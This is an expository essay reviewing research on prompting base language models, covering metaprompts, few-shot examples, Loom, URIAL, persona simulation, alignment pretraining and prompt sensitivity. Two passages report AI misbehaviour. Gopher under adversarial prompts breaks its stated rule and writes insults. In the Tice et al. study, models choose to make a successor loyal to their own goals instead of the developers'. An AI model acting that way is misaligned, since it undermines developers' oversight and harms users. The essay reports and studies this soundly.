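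The sixth technique is the metaprompt, a general opening that leads the model to write the specific prompt itself. Reynolds and McDonell give the example "This problem asks us to". Someone checking a lease might add "Before signing a lease like this one, a careful tenant would", and the model would then produce a checklist to work through. Longer metaprompts are templates with blanks. One describes an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. The model fills in what sort of expert the question needs, then a name, then the answer. When the question was how to make advanced AI safe, the model described someone who had thought a lot about the problem and then named Elon Musk.

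The demonstrations of these last two techniques are weaker than they look. In one, GPT-3 works through a small algebra problem after the line "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." The problem defines f(x) as x times x and asks for f(f(3)). GPT-3 answered 27, but the right answer is 81, since f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. The paper prints the output without comment, and nobody pointed out the mistake for months. Another figure applies the same line to a test question that asks which pair of words is related in the way "braggart" is related to "modesty". GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step procedure, and the figure stops there. When the model continued, it followed the procedure to a wrong answer. It fell into a pattern of rejecting each pair because one word was "not the opposite" of the other, including the right pair, "fledgling" and "experience".

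So these prompts elicited step-by-step reasoning, but the reasoning wasn't reliably correct. The Expert Generator's story format can also lead the model to follow narrative conventions instead of answering the question. Given the algebra question in this template, the model wrote a scene in which the mathematician John von Neumann stared silently at the narrator, however often the narrator repeated the question.

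### The translation test

Reynolds and McDonell tested three kinds of prompt for translating French into English on two GPT-3 models, Babbage and the larger Curie. The first followed the format in OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper. The second, which they call the simple colon prompt, labelled the text only with "French:" and "English:". The third introduced a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates" the phrase. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much a translation's words and short phrases overlap with those of a human translation.

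| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI format, no example | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI format, one example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon, no example | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no example | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The paper's main claim is that the colon prompt with no examples beats OpenAI's format with ten. It did on Curie, by 33.3 to 27.9, but lost on Babbage, by 23.5 to 25.1. The masterful translator prompt beat the ten-example format on both models, so the broader claim that a prompt with no examples can do better than one with ten still holds.

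The stronger evidence comes from comparing the colon prompt with and without examples. Adding ten examples raised its score by only 0.1 points on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage, so examples added almost nothing once the layout had made the task clear. Adding a single example lowered the score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and attributed this drop to semantic contamination.

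There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. OpenAI had reported 31.4 with one example for a model of the size Reynolds and McDonell took Curie to be, but their rerun using OpenAI's format scored only 24.1. They suggest that OpenAI's service had changed or that some settings were different. OpenAI's published score with 64 examples was 38.3, higher than anything in the rerun, and limits on the service prevented Reynolds and McDonell from repeating that test. The models' sizes are also uncertain. Reynolds and McDonell took them to have 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, but *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) puts them at about 1.3 and 6.7 billion. If that is right, the fair comparison for Curie is OpenAI's 36.4 for a 6.7-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, and the gap shrinks from 5.0 points to 3.1.

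An average score also doesn't show how a model failed. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the models often wrote another French sentence instead of a translation, or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Suppose a model scores about 33 when it translates, but writes something else two times in five. Its overall score would be roughly 20, which would suggest poor French even though the problem was that the prompt failed to communicate the task. Reynolds and McDonell recommend that benchmarks report results both with and without such cases. They did not do this for their own test, so their results don't show how much of Curie's improvement came from better translations and how much from more frequent attempts.

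They say that simple format changes also helped with most of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts, especially for question answering, but give no figures for those.

### Whether examples teach a task or locate it

Reynolds and McDonell argue that "learners" is often the wrong word in the title of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". Ten translated sentence pairs are too few to teach anyone French, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the network, and the examples mainly show which ability to use. They call this process task location. Xie and colleagues have a similar theory, in which examples help the model infer a concept it learned in training.

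Wei and colleagues tested the idea by giving models examples that contradicted what the models had learned. They used six classification tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained 16 examples of each class, and in the extreme condition every label was flipped, with good reviews marked negative and bad ones positive. The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that used the examples only to recognize the task would still score well above 50%, while one that followed the flipped labels would score below 50%.

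How far accuracy fell depended on the model. Text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with post-training, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had always followed the reversed labels, so it followed them most of the time. PaLM, a base model from Google, fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell only to about chance, so the reversed labels made their answers less accurate but did not reverse them.

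In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". The larger models lost little accuracy, while the smaller ones lost a lot. A model could not have learned in pretraining that "foo" meant a bad review, so it had to learn that from the examples.

This is a serious problem for the claim that examples only locate tasks. The examples have to supply the rule for the particular prompt, even if, as a defender could reply, "sort these into two groups with made-up names" and "give the opposite of the usual label" are familiar tasks. If locating a task includes working out a new rule from examples, it is hard to see what would count as learning one.

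Reynolds and McDonell may still have been mostly right about the models they used, since no GPT-3 model in the later study could override what it had learned. The answer also seems to depend on the task. In translation, the examples contain only a tiny fraction of the necessary knowledge, whereas in the "foo" and "bar" experiment they contain the one fact the model lacks. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM post-trained to follow instructions, was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels but worse at following reversed ones, and never did worse than guessing.

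### Framing the text as a document

A prompt can set a task without mentioning it, by looking like the kind of document in which the task gets done. Janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers more accurately when the prompt resembled a demonstration of list.sort(), Python's list-sorting function. An online tutorial might show a list, a line of code that sorts it, and the output, which is almost always correct because a computer produced it. Such a prompt elicits a process, with no character involved. In janus's sorting tests, adding solved examples after a plain description of the task made the results steadily worse.

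The writer Gwern Branwen, who began experimenting with GPT-3 in June 2020, suggests a similar approach in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020), which is to imagine that somebody has already written the text one wants and ask how its first few sentences would sound. To get a simple summary, for example, the prompt can begin with a parent explaining that their second grader has asked what a passage means. The parent's remark establishes who the summary is for and how difficult it can be.

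Some prompt changes help for reasons unrelated to genre. Branwen reports that GPT-3 did arithmetic much better when large numbers were written with commas. This is probably because the model processes numbers as tokens rather than digits, and without commas the tokenizer may split similar numbers in quite different ways. A theory about authors and documents wouldn't predict this effect, or at least not one so large.

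Branwen mostly used GPT-3 for poems, parodies and other fiction, including a re-creation of the poetry-writing machine in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. To compare models, Branwen counted how many samples it took to find one worth showing. It took 50 to 100 poems with the largest version of GPT-2, the previous model, and about five, sometimes only three, with GPT-3 and a good prompt. The counts depend on one person's taste, and the prompts differed, but the drop is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference between the models.

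The way a prompt frames a text affects the quality of the output as well as its content. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Sabeti (2020) gave GPT-3 the title and author of an invented story, "They Come From The Earth", and changed only the line above them. One version described an award-winning short story, another just a short story, and a third began "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". Sabeti predicted in advance how the prompts would rank in quality and published the first five stories from each of four prompts. He left out four outputs, including a summary and a copyright notice, because they weren't stories.

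The award-winning version produced a story with a crowd gathered round a tall ship "like pilgrims at an altar". The prompt Sabeti had ranked last produced one in which children find something wriggling in the dirt, their parents call in scientists, and the scientists identify cockroaches. Sabeti concluded that the results matched the prediction, but he knew which prompt each story came from, and the groups overlap in quality. One of the "plz enjoy" openings, about invaders who bore up through the earth's crust into a small coastal town, is better than some of the stories from the plainer prompts. Still, Sabeti published the first five outputs from every prompt, which makes this better evidence than a single impressive story.

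Asking for quality can also lead a base model to invent evidence. In *Virtual Comments*, a later note, Branwen considers using a language model to write feedback on drafts in the style of LessWrong users. Readers there vote on comments, so one option is to condition a base model on a high score. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, had shown Branwen some outputs of this kind. High-scoring comments often contain strong evidence, such as citations or personal experience, so the model makes some up. In response to a draft proposing a new technique, it might falsely claim that "Gwern" had tried it more than a hundred times and it never worked.

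Branwen also suggests putting the score after the comment, so that the model writes first and the program discards anything to which the model then gives a low score. This might help with a different problem, that a model may not be able to write a good comment on demand. It probably wouldn't stop the inventions. If $c$ is a comment, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid \text{high score}) \propto P(\text{high score} \mid c) \, P(c)$$

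The right-hand side describes writing comments freely and keeping those that score well, so a model with consistent probabilities would produce the same mixture either way. An invented experiment scores well as long as the model can't distinguish it from a real one. To catch it, a filter would need information from outside the model, such as whether the citation exists.

### Steering a text as it grows

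Even after a good opening, the text can change direction, because whatever the model writes becomes evidence about the rest of the text. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes how this can produce characters who suspect that they are fictional. GPT-3 writes a Victorian story and mistakenly gives a woman a cell phone, so it must then continue a text in which Victorians have cell phones. People who write such texts on purpose are often writing about dreams or simulations, so ordinary prediction leads the characters to remark on the oddities of their world. Similarly, GPT-3 sometimes repeated a phrase many times and then wrote that the text was the output of a language model. Its training data included web pages about GPT-2, which was known for getting stuck in the same way.

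A writer can regain control by stepping out of the story and addressing the author whom the text implies. Halfway through a dull chapter, the writer might add in brackets, "Note to self: cut the weather, and let her find the letter before dinner." The text now looks like a working draft, and a revised scene would be a natural continuation. But the model continues the note as it would any other text, so it may produce another page of notes instead.

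There is little evidence about how well this works. The closest case comes from janus's appendix to *Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023). In a story on AI Dungeon, a character broke off a fight to describe a "Loom of Time" that wove possible futures together. Janus copied the story at that point and nudged another character into asking about the loom. One of the branches contained an operating manual for it. Janus had wanted a tool for exploring many continuations at once, and later built one called Loom.

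Loom displays a text as a tree. The user asks for several continuations from the same point, reads them, picks one and asks again. The user can also return to an earlier point and follow a different branch. Janus calls the method "manual iterative rejection sampling" and usually makes a new choice within a paragraph. The number of continuations ranges from fewer than five to around a hundred. Janus writes very little by hand, perhaps half a sentence or a single word, and says that selection alone can take a text almost anywhere. The largest tree came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

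This method needs a model whose continuations vary, which is why janus almost always uses base models. Post-training can reduce that variety. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an older GPT-3 gave different answers when asked for a random number, but InstructGPT, at the same temperature and with one particular wording, nearly always output 63.

Kees and janus propose that researchers on AI safety work with base models in this way, with the human supplying all the goals and the model supplying ideas. They call such a partnership a cyborg and hope it would be safer than building AI agents to do the research. They admit that much of the evidence is anecdotal. Janus says GPT-3 was too weak to help much directly with safety research, and that the main benefit was a better understanding of language models. That claim has some support, since janus reports writing in 2020 about why it helps to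 make a model reason in steps, about two years before the idea became widely known.

However, selection makes the results hard to interpret. If a user picks the best of eight continuations at each of ten points, the model alone would have to produce a continuation from its own top eighth ten times in a row to do as well. The probability of that is $(1/8)^{10}$, or about one in a billion. A large part of the quality therefore comes from the person choosing, even if the model wrote every word. In the Loom story, janus says that the manual could not have appeared without all the choices that had been bringing the text closer to what was on janus's mind. Astral Codex Ten calls another example from the same period, a Harry Potter story whose characters seem to understand how they are being generated, a "rigged demo". Janus had chosen a favourite from many branches, and the blog then quoted the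 best parts.

A demonstration of this kind shows that the model can produce a behaviour, but not how often it does. If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand samples, someone who draws a thousand has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and the published example will look the same as an example of a behaviour that occurs half the time. Even an honest record of a few attempts is consistent with a wide range of true rates. If the true rate were 55%, five unselected tries would all succeed about one time in twenty.

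## Experiments that build a character from text alone

To measure how reliably a prompt turns a base model into a helpful assistant or a believable stranger, researchers have to fix the prompt in advance, run it on many inputs, and compare the results with those of a model that has been trained further.

### Fourteen conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by prompting it with fourteen sample conversations. The prompt was 4,600 words long, and two of the researchers wrote it quickly, before they had designed any tests. The assistant in the conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. It never has to refuse a dangerous request, because no one makes one.

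They tested this prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their main test had about 200 items, each pairing a better and a worse response to a query, and they checked which response the model favoured. With the prompt, models favoured the better response more often, especially the larger models. The prompt helped even with harmful requests, which the sample conversations didn't cover. The mixture formula would predict this, since someone who has been courteous and careful for fourteen conversations is unlikely to help with a harmful request.

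The prompt also reduced toxicity, as measured by an automatic detector. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, and when the opening text was itself toxic, the prompt reduced toxicity more in those models.

Contractors then talked to pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest replies, making about 6,000 comparisons. A prompt with one sample conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt with fourteen. Askell and colleagues left out models with no prompt, because those would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of a reply. The ratings therefore can't show how much the prompt helped compared with no prompt at all.

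A prompt this long takes up space in the model's limited context and costs computing time whenever the model runs. Askell and colleagues' solution was context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. Let $C$ be the prompt, $X$ a passage of ordinary text, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

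The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The original model is given the passage with the prompt, and the new model is given the passage without it. Training adjusts the new model until its predictions match the original's.

Training on the text of the prompt would have a different effect from distillation. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Training a model on the list makes it more likely to produce such lists, but doesn't make it begin its next text with 64. In the same way, training on the fourteen conversations makes similar conversations more likely, whereas distillation makes the model continue as though those conversations were in its prompt.

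Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many of the tests. Contractors still preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation lost something.

The prompted assistant had clear faults. It made things up in conversation. Small models wrote worse Python code with the prompt than without it, although the two largest wrote better code with it. Askell and colleagues also doubted that a prompt could make a model honest about itself. An assistant modelled on helpful people may mislead users by implying that it can book a flight, which would be true of a human assistant but not of the software.

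### Prompting against fine-tuning

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its base model Gopher, compares a prompt with further training more directly. Given only the question "What am I thinking?", Gopher wrote about lying awake at 12:37 am or which films to watch after the Golden Globes. DeepMind's researchers then wrote a prompt that described Gopher's role and started a conversation between Gopher and a fictional user. In that conversation, Gopher was respectful, avoided offensive language and could decline certain kinds of question.

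They also trained a second version of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue selected from the web. In 1,400 ratings comparing replies from the two versions, raters preferred each half the time.

Both versions had the dialogue prompt, so this result shows only that the extra training added nothing the raters noticed beyond the prompt's effect. The training text was also ordinary dialogue from the web, whereas post-training normally uses examples and ratings of good assistance. And with 1,400 ratings, a true preference of 52 to 48 could easily have gone undetected.

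The prompted character was often wrong and sounded sure of itself. It named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open, gave $e^{i\pi} + 1$ as 2 (it is 0), and said it was certain of its answers.

The prompted Gopher wasn't robust against hostile users either. In parallel work, Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write provocative messages, and the prompted Gopher responded with insults and discriminatory jokes. It began one reply by saying it was ignoring the request not to discuss political, social and religious issues. A prompt that contains a rule can be continued with a character who mentions the rule and then breaks it.

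### Three examples in an assistant's style

Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got much closer to a finished assistant with a much shorter prompt. Their method, URIAL, uses a prompt of 1,011 tokens. The prompt opens with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from the system prompt of Meta's Llama-2-chat, and continues with three questions and model answers. The questions ask about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money.

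The answers imitate ChatGPT's style. They restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list where useful, and end with a short summary. The answer about the friend expresses sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea, and suggests something better.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary ones for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table gives average scores out of 5.

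| Method | Llama-2-7b | Mistral-7b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question in a simple template | 2.90 | – | 3.33 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | – | – |
| Base model, examples chosen to resemble each question | 3.72 | – | – |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| Developer's post-trained version | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat the post-trained versions of two of the three models. Most of its advantage over plain examples presumably comes from the style of the answers and the opening description. The choice of questions seems to matter little, since a different set of three examples scored 4.64 on Mistral-7b, almost the same as the original.

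The scores partly reflect the judges' preferences, because OpenAI's models did the scoring and the prompt copies habits that OpenAI's training had rewarded. Human raters agreed with the models' judgments in 87.8% of paired comparisons, so these preferences are not unique to GPT-4, but people can also be swayed by tidy formatting. URIAL remained weak at coding, mathematics and science, as did the post-trained open models. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. Their evidence that the method can sustain a long conversation is a case study.

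To explain why such a short prompt works, the researchers compared Llama-2-7b with its post-trained version one token at a time. The post-trained model wrote an answer. For each token in it, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements were over words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

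Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. The comparison favors the base model more than real use would, because the base model is always given the start of the post-trained model's answer. In an answer of 250 tokens, about 20 would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and a helpful answer could turn into a forum thread at any of them. The experiment does show why openings are so valuable, since the base model could continue fluently to the right answer after "Thank you for asking! The".

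URIAL also depended on existing assistants. Their developers had used post-training to find a manner that people liked, which Lin and colleagues could then describe and demonstrate in a page and a half.

### Imitating ordinary people

Other researchers want a model to play the user instead of the assistant. They use simulated users to test chatbots and simulated respondents to try out surveys. Most ask a post-trained model to play these roles. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that a base model is usually better at it.

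The study used conversations from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI systems, and two sets in which people work together on a task such as planning a trip. It tested seven pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model wrote a person's next message eight times for each context. The base models received only the conversation so far, while the post-trained models also received an instruction to continue it as the user.

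One test compared the probability a model assigned to its own messages with the probability it assigned to messages people had written. These should be about equal for a perfect imitator. They were nearly equal for the base models, but the post-trained models assigned much higher probability to their own messages than to human ones. Another test used MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and the two sets of AI chats, and post-trained models scored substantially lower. Base models also gave more varied replies to the same Reddit context than post-trained models did.

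In the trip-planning conversations, post-trained models playing the user went wrong by treating their private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating, as instructions to carry out immediately. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, the human user and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained model said it was good, then asked for places to visit that were "COVID friendly" and had outdoor seating. Post-trained models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The real gap is probably smaller, because the post-trained models repeated the wording of the list, which made their wishes easier for the automatic annotator to spot.

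The base models' advantage was smaller in the order of conversational moves, such as making a request and then giving a detail. Kang and colleagues measured how far sequences of three moves differed from human ones, with 0 meaning identical. Mistral-Small-24B scored 0.330 as a base model and 0.346 after post-training. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B was slightly closer to people than its base model, at 0.321 against 0.325, and clearly closer when the researchers counted single moves.

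A "tandem" of two models got the best result here, 0.280. The base model writes several candidate messages, and a post-trained model picks one without changing it. This works like janus's Loom, but with a second model choosing instead of a person. The tandem kept nearly all of the base model's variety and filtered out messages that didn't fit the conversation.

Base models therefore seem better at reproducing the range of short replies that many different people would give. They are less dependable when a simulated person has to pursue one goal over a long conversation, because they sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of the goal. Both kinds of model struggle to play someone who knows less than they do. Kang and colleagues report that base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.

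The post-trained models might have done better with a more careful prompt than a short instruction to continue as the user. The pretraining data may also have included some of these public conversations, which could partly explain the near-perfect MAUVE scores but would not explain why post-training lowered them.

Matching a whole population also doesn't produce a stable individual, since two runs from the same prompt may give the character different families and opinions. Kang and colleagues recommend adding each new detail to the prompt before asking the next question, because the model otherwise doesn't carry it from one run to the next.

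### Why a newer base model may produce a different character

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, a written dialogue with an AI was most likely fiction or an interview. Newer training text also includes transcripts of real assistants and much debate about them, which changes the prior weights in the mixture formula. The same prompt can therefore elicit a different character from a newer base model.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked two small base models the same questions about consciousness and inner life. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a text collection assembled before assistant transcripts were common, and OLMo 2 was trained on a later collection that includes them. In 42,500 continuations, Pythia produced only 62 (0.15%) in which a speaker called itself an AI, and all of them were accidents of wording. It usually answered as a person, for example someone discussing meditation.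 At the end of its pretraining, OLMo 2 produced such statements in 1.8% of its continuations.

Even in OLMo 2, 74% of these statements came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. When the prompt only asked the question, the rate was 0.8%. Third-person references to an AI were far more common, at 29% of all continuations. Šekrst concludes that the base model had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, but did not speak as one by default.

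The phrase counts are broadly consistent with this. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. In Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's training text, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. Phrases such as "the chatbot said" occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile, but Dolma is nearly seven times as large, so their rate in Dolma is only about one and a half times as high. The two models also differ in size and in much of their other training text, so the comparison doesn't show that text about AI accounts for the whole difference between them.

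Models' internal activations offer some evidence about what the assistant is made of before post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations of post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to the default assistant character. It reports that when the base versions were pushed along this direction while completing sentences in which a speaker described themselves, the speakers tended to become types of helpful people and talked less about spiritual or religious purposes. The assistant's link with being an AI seems to come later, in post-training.

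### Changing what the training text says about AI

A cleaner test is to train several models that differ only in their training text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

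They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. Some scenarios resembled situations described in the synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and the researchers had written no documents to match them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

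| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The prompts were the same throughout, so the training text changed the character that "AI assistant" called up. The evidence is much stronger for good examples than for bad ones. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 51% could mean the model had no preference. The added stories of bad behaviour also made no difference on scenarios without matching documents. With good examples, the rate on those scenarios fell to 6%, which guessing or memorized answers can't explain.

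Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real situation, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and see how much the results vary by chance. Still, the experiment shows that a prompt writer who uses the words "AI assistant" is relying on whatever the model has read about such assistants, and naming a character in a prompt gives the writer no control over what the model has read about it.

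### What remains for post-training

The differences between these models shrank after post-training but did not disappear. Tice and colleagues gave all four the same further training and a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary web text. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so a finished assistant doesn't simply imitate its pretraining text. They raise the possibility that a model with more examples of bad behaviour learns to recognize it, which makes it easier for later training to suppress.

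Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to put the assistant into the pretraining text. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents. In each comment, a character with a fixed set of values reflected on what it had just read. A special assistant marker came before each comment and later introduced the assistant's replies in post-training. The marker worked rather like a character's name in a play script, since the model learned from many examples what sort of lines follow it.

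The models all had 3 billion parameters and received the same post-training. Models that had seen the comments from the start of pretraining followed the written values more closely and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar dilemmas. Models that saw them only near the end showed no such improvement in the dilemmas, though they resisted attempts to provoke harmful answers at least as well.

Tice and colleagues had found that adding their documents late gave most of the benefit. After post-training, their model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time when the documents came in the last 1% of training, and 13.2% when they were spread throughout. The two studies used different texts, tests and post-training, so it isn't clear which difference explains why their results disagree.

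Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character in the comments. Putting a character into the training text was therefore not enough, and post-training still had to attach the assistant to that character. They tested the models only after post-training, so their results don't show how well a prompt alone could have elicited the character.

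Šekrst found that the first stage of OLMo 2's post-training raised the share of continuations in which the speaker called itself an AI from 1.8% to 31.1%. This stage used about 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations, compared with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The share was 33.8% for the finished model, but it fell to 5.2% when Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak and gave the model the same questions as plain text.

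## Experiments on wording and on how long prompting advice lasts

The drop that Šekrst measured after removing the turn markers is an extreme case of prompt sensitivity, a change in a model's output when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. Researchers usually measure it by running the same test questions with several versions of a prompt and comparing the scores. Early measurements found very large gaps between scores, but some of those differences came from how researchers scored the answers.

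### Order, answer bias and layout

The order of the examples in a few-shot prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy, even though the same examples define the same task in any order. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) arranged four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. With these prompts, GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes classified new reviews as positive or negative. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. An order that worked well for one model could also work badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next largest.

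They also ranked the orders by accuracy on each model and compared the rankings. The rankings for the versions of GPT-3 with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. This is less surprising given that the larger model did well with nearly any order. Its accuracy on film reviews averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, against 10.7 points for the smaller model, so its ranking mostly reflects noise. But on one of the ten other tasks, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

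Much of this instability comes from the model's bias towards one answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that reordering four examples could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of it, and words that were common in its training text. For example, after three positive examples and a final negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

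They measured the lean by replacing the review with the text "N/A", which is neither good nor bad. After one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Their correction divides the probability of each answer $y$ by the probability that the same answer received for "N/A":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{examples, review})}{P(y \mid \text{examples, "N/A"})}$$

Suppose a lukewarm review gets 0.58 for positive and 0.42 for negative. Dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives scores of 0.94 and 1.10, so the answer changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by as much as 30 points. With one prompt, the model would have been 94% accurate if the threshold for calling a review positive had been 0.68 rather than 0.5. The model could distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but the prompt had shifted the point at which it switched answers. This bias is only part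 of the explanation, since Lu and colleagues still found large differences between orders after applying the same correction.

A prompt's layout also affects a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the formatting, such as capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a label and the style of numbering. "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -". For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

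With ten random formats per task, the median spread across several Llama-2 and Falcon models was 7.5 points, and the largest, on Llama-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56 in a search over 320 formats. People tend to quote the maximum, which comes from a single task. The spread also compares the best and worst formats, so it overstates the difference a writer would see between two formats picked at random.

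Even so, 7.5 points is enough to make comparisons between models unreliable. When Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B beat the other by at least two points with one format, the losing model won by at least two points with another format 14% of the time. How well a format worked on one model was only weakly related to how well it worked on another, so a list of good formats would not have stayed useful as models changed.

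### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by checking which of the allowed answers it gave the highest probability. That is a reasonable test of a base model following a pattern of examples. But a post-trained model may begin with "The correct answer is" whatever the format. In that case, the probability it gives to "A" or "B" as the next token is a poor guide to the answer it would have written.

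Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much difference this makes. They wrote 12 templates for each of six benchmarks and ran them on seven post-trained models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the answers once by the usual rigid methods and once by giving a second model the correct answer and asking whether the reply matched it. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under rigid scoring and half a point with a model as judge. Judging by a model also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the rigid scorer already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed.

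So a good part of the reported sensitivity was a scoring error, at least for post-trained models. Wording can still change individual answers, though. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the answers to 48% of these questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. Across all six benchmarks, the share was 27%. These changes can cancel out in an average score but still affect a user who asks a single question.

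Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School found a similar pattern with many more repetitions in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025). They put all 198 GPQA Diamond questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". On the most affected questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by about 60 percentage points between the two, with the polite prompt doing better on some and worse on others. Over the whole set, the choice made no significant difference to GPT-4o. The share of questions that GPT-4o-mini got right more than half the time was 6.6 percentage points higher with the polite prompt, but that was one comparison among many.

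The models ran at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token. If two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can switch a model from usually choosing one to usually choosing the other. So a swing of 60 points doesn't necessarily mean that "please" had a large effect inside the model.

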